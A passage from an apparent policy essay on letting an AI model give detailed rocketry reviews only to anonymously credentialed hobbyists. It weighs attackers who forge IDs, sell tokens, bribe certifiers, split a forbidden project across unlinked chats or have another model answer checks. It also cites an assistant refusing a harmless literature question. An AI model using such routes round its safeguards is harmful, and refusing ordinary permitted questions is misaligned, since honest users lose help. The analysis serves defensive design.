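| 50% | None | 10,000 |
| 75% | 25% | 15,000 |
| 75% | 75% | 5,000 |
| All | 25% | The gate never pays |

Attackers probably switch more often because they have a stronger reason to. Campbell and colleagues make a similar point about computer security, where attackers can choose tools that never refuse while defenders usually depend on models with safety training.

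When both groups switch at the same rate, the ratio stays at 5,000, but the gate stops two attackers instead of eight and still costs the same to run. An honest flyer who switches may also lose the warnings that the company's assistant gives everyone. If the open model is worse than the company's, the gate keeps some value even when every attacker switches.

### Four attackers

The impostor has never certified. Claiming otherwise in the chat achieves nothing, and nobody can forge the association's signature without its private key, so the impostor has to deceive the association. This would be fairly easy if the association accepted uploaded documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes OnlyFake, an underground service that sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than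 10,000. When Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on unfamiliar synthetic ID cards, even the strongest model accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

Vinogradov (2026) is less alarmed in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* Vinogradov found that several public image generators copied the look of a document but not the textures that real printing and security features leave. Vinogradov thinks OnlyFake probably relied on templates and ordinary image editing, with AI in a minor role. Both papers can be right, because a fake that an expert would reject may still pass an automated check of a phone photograph.

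Level 2 largely avoids the problem because someone watches a real rocket fly. The association's refusal to accept video has become more useful now that AI can generate it. An impostor's best remaining option is to steal a member's credential. Friedrichs, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware*, show how to tie an anonymous credential to one device so that a copied file won't work on another.

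The credential seller is a real Level 2 flyer who lets strangers use their tokens. Tying a credential to a device doesn't prevent this because the owner can lend the device, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out. The seller can also keep the device and send tokens on a buyer's behalf. *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) calls this a proof proxy attack and says anonymous credential systems can't detect it.

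The monthly limit helps deter sales, because a seller has only 20 conversations to sell and loses each one they sell. Cryptographers have proposed stronger deterrents. *No Honor Among Crooks* (Kretzler and Li, 2025) builds on an earlier idea of tying each token to a secret the seller values, so that selling the token means giving up the secret. In the original version, a seller could avoid this by keeping the secret and helping the buyer use the token. In the new version, the buyer can steal the secret while being helped, without the seller noticing, so the seller has to trust the buyer.

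Mishra and colleagues instead attach the user's encrypted identity to every proof. Decrypting it requires a legal process involving law enforcement, a court and an independent privacy group, and the encryption adds 13–16% to the computation on the user's device. The company would also have to store an encrypted identity with every conversation, which would be excessive for parachute advice. The monthly limit is probably enough for rocketry. A stronger deterrent might also punish mentors, because the company can't tell a seller from a flyer who uses a token to help a 15-year-old with a first large rocket.

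The patient learner joins the club already planning an attack, flies well and earns Level 2 honestly. Cryptography can't stop this person, just as code review didn't stop Jia Tan at XZ Utils. The weapons rule still applies, but the learner can get around it by splitting a forbidden project across 20 conversations that the company can't connect. A monthly pseudonym would let the company connect them, but it would somewhat reduce every honest flyer's privacy. The learner may not gain much from the assistant, though, after a year or two of asking experienced flyers the same things in person.

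The corrupt certifier signs for flights that never happened. NAR normally wants a team to judge a Level 2 flight, but one person with a Level 3 certificate can do it alone, so the scheme needs only one dishonest certifier. The buyers still have to join, pass the exam and pay dues. If 30 of them do, they could open 600 conversations a month.

The association has the best chance of noticing, because it knows who certified whom and can question a certifier who passes unusually many people. It can then withhold new tokens from the flyers that certifier passed until they fly in front of somebody else, much as the FCC ordered retests after the irregular radio exams in Oklahoma. It could also require two approvals before it issues a credential. *T3AT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for anonymous tokens that several parties must authorise.

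The company has fewer options. If it sees misuse, it knows that the association signed the token but not who certified the flyer. It can stop accepting the association's key, but that would also cut off every honest member. The association could narrow the search by using a separate key for each local club. But if 1,500 flyers belonged to 30 clubs of equal size, each flyer would be hidden among 50 people instead of 1,500.

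### Trust earned in the conversation

Someone who lives far from any club might ask to prove their skill directly to the assistant, by answering questions about stability or uploading a build log with photographs and measurements. An experienced club member might learn a lot from such a log, but the applicant can have another model answer the assistant's questions and write the log.

Two studies of the job site Freelancer.com measured what happens to written evidence when AI makes it easy to produce. One of them, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), found that employers used to value applications tailored to the job, which took effort to write and predicted who would finish the work. A clearly better-tailored application improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. After AI writing tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish. In a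 simulation in which written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between tailored letters and replies from employers fell by 52% after a job site introduced its own writing tool. The link also weakened for letters that workers had written without the tool. A home builder who really kept a careful log would have the same problem, because the assistant couldn't tell that log from a generated one. Employers gave more weight to workers' past records on the site, which Cui and colleagues note may favour established workers over newcomers.

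Third-party records, such as the purchase histories that Breckenridge and colleagues used to score expertise, are better evidence than an uploaded log because they are harder to fake. But buying parts doesn't show that anyone assembled them properly.

In *When AI Rejects Your Questions*, Bryson proposes combining weak clues about users into a trust score. Bryson had asked an assistant whether anyone had published a paper that combined two laboratory techniques. It refused to answer, and Bryson then found such a paper with an ordinary search. Under the proposal, users would start with a low score, gain points for things like connecting through a university network, and lose points for suspicious questions. The score would also depend on whether a question sounds expert, which is easy to fake with AI. A campus guest would get the university points, as Bryson admits, while a home experimenter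 would not. Users would also lose points for asking how the score worked, so honest people couldn't find out why their scores were low.

A model that judged people from conversation might also be unfair. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulations in which five models made decisions about people, such as how much money to lend them. The models responded sensibly to signs of competence and honesty, but they were more rigid than human participants and showed stronger demographic bias. Some consistently favoured older and male loan applicants. None of these decisions involved dangerous knowledge, but a user's age, sex or religion could easily come up in a long conversation about a hobby.

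In this scheme, nothing a user says can unlock reviews. The assistant still asks questions, because an honest flyer has no reason to cheat and the answers may reveal a mistake. If Ana can't say how she found her rocket's centre of gravity, the assistant explains how to measure it before reviewing anything else, and suggests that she show the rocket to someone at her club. It shouldn't cancel her access, because flyers would then learn to hide what they don't know.

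### Where the design fits

The scheme suits hobbies in which accidents are the main danger. A malicious request for a parachute review is unlikely to cause an extra $100,000 of harm on average, so the gate probably isn't worth having just to stop attackers. The best argument for it is that it protects untrained people who mean well. An assistant can only review the measurements it is given, and a beginner who has measured badly may take a reassuring answer as permission to fly. A Level 2 flyer is more likely to notice that something is wrong, and if they fly at a club launch, a safety officer will inspect the rocket.

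The best argument against the gate is that beginners may go ahead anyway and get hurt by a mistake that a review might have caught but general advice might not. Nobody has measured whether reviews make untrained people safer or bolder. If they make people safer, the company should drop the gate and review everybody's rockets. The company could test this cautiously by giving reviews to a random group of uncertified users with small rockets and comparing their failed flights with those of similar users who got only general advice.

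The design does not suit biology that could cause mass casualties. If refusing an honest researcher costs $1,000 and helping a malicious one does an average of $1 billion of harm, the ratio is a million, far above the 30,000 at which the company should refuse everyone. A certificate of competence like Level 2 would not keep out a skilled attacker, and after an outbreak investigators would have no name to start from.

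The strongest reply is that a much better gate would change the answer. If it admitted 90% of honest researchers and only one malicious person in 1,000, refusing everyone would be the better policy only above a ratio of about nine million. At a ratio of a million, using the gate would be better than either refusing everyone or answering everyone. Wybitul adds that leaving the questions open is also dangerous, and cites a study in which leading models had more tacit knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. But closing the subject completely would keep that knowledge from people who develop vaccines.

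But nobody has shown that any credential keeps out 999 of every 1,000 malicious applicants, and there are too few known attackers to test whether one does. A biology gate would need at least named users, an institution that supervises them, and records that the company can read together, so it couldn't offer the anonymity that makes the rocketry version attractive. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into pieces that are all essential to harmless work, in which case the company couldn't restrict any piece without obstructing legitimate research.
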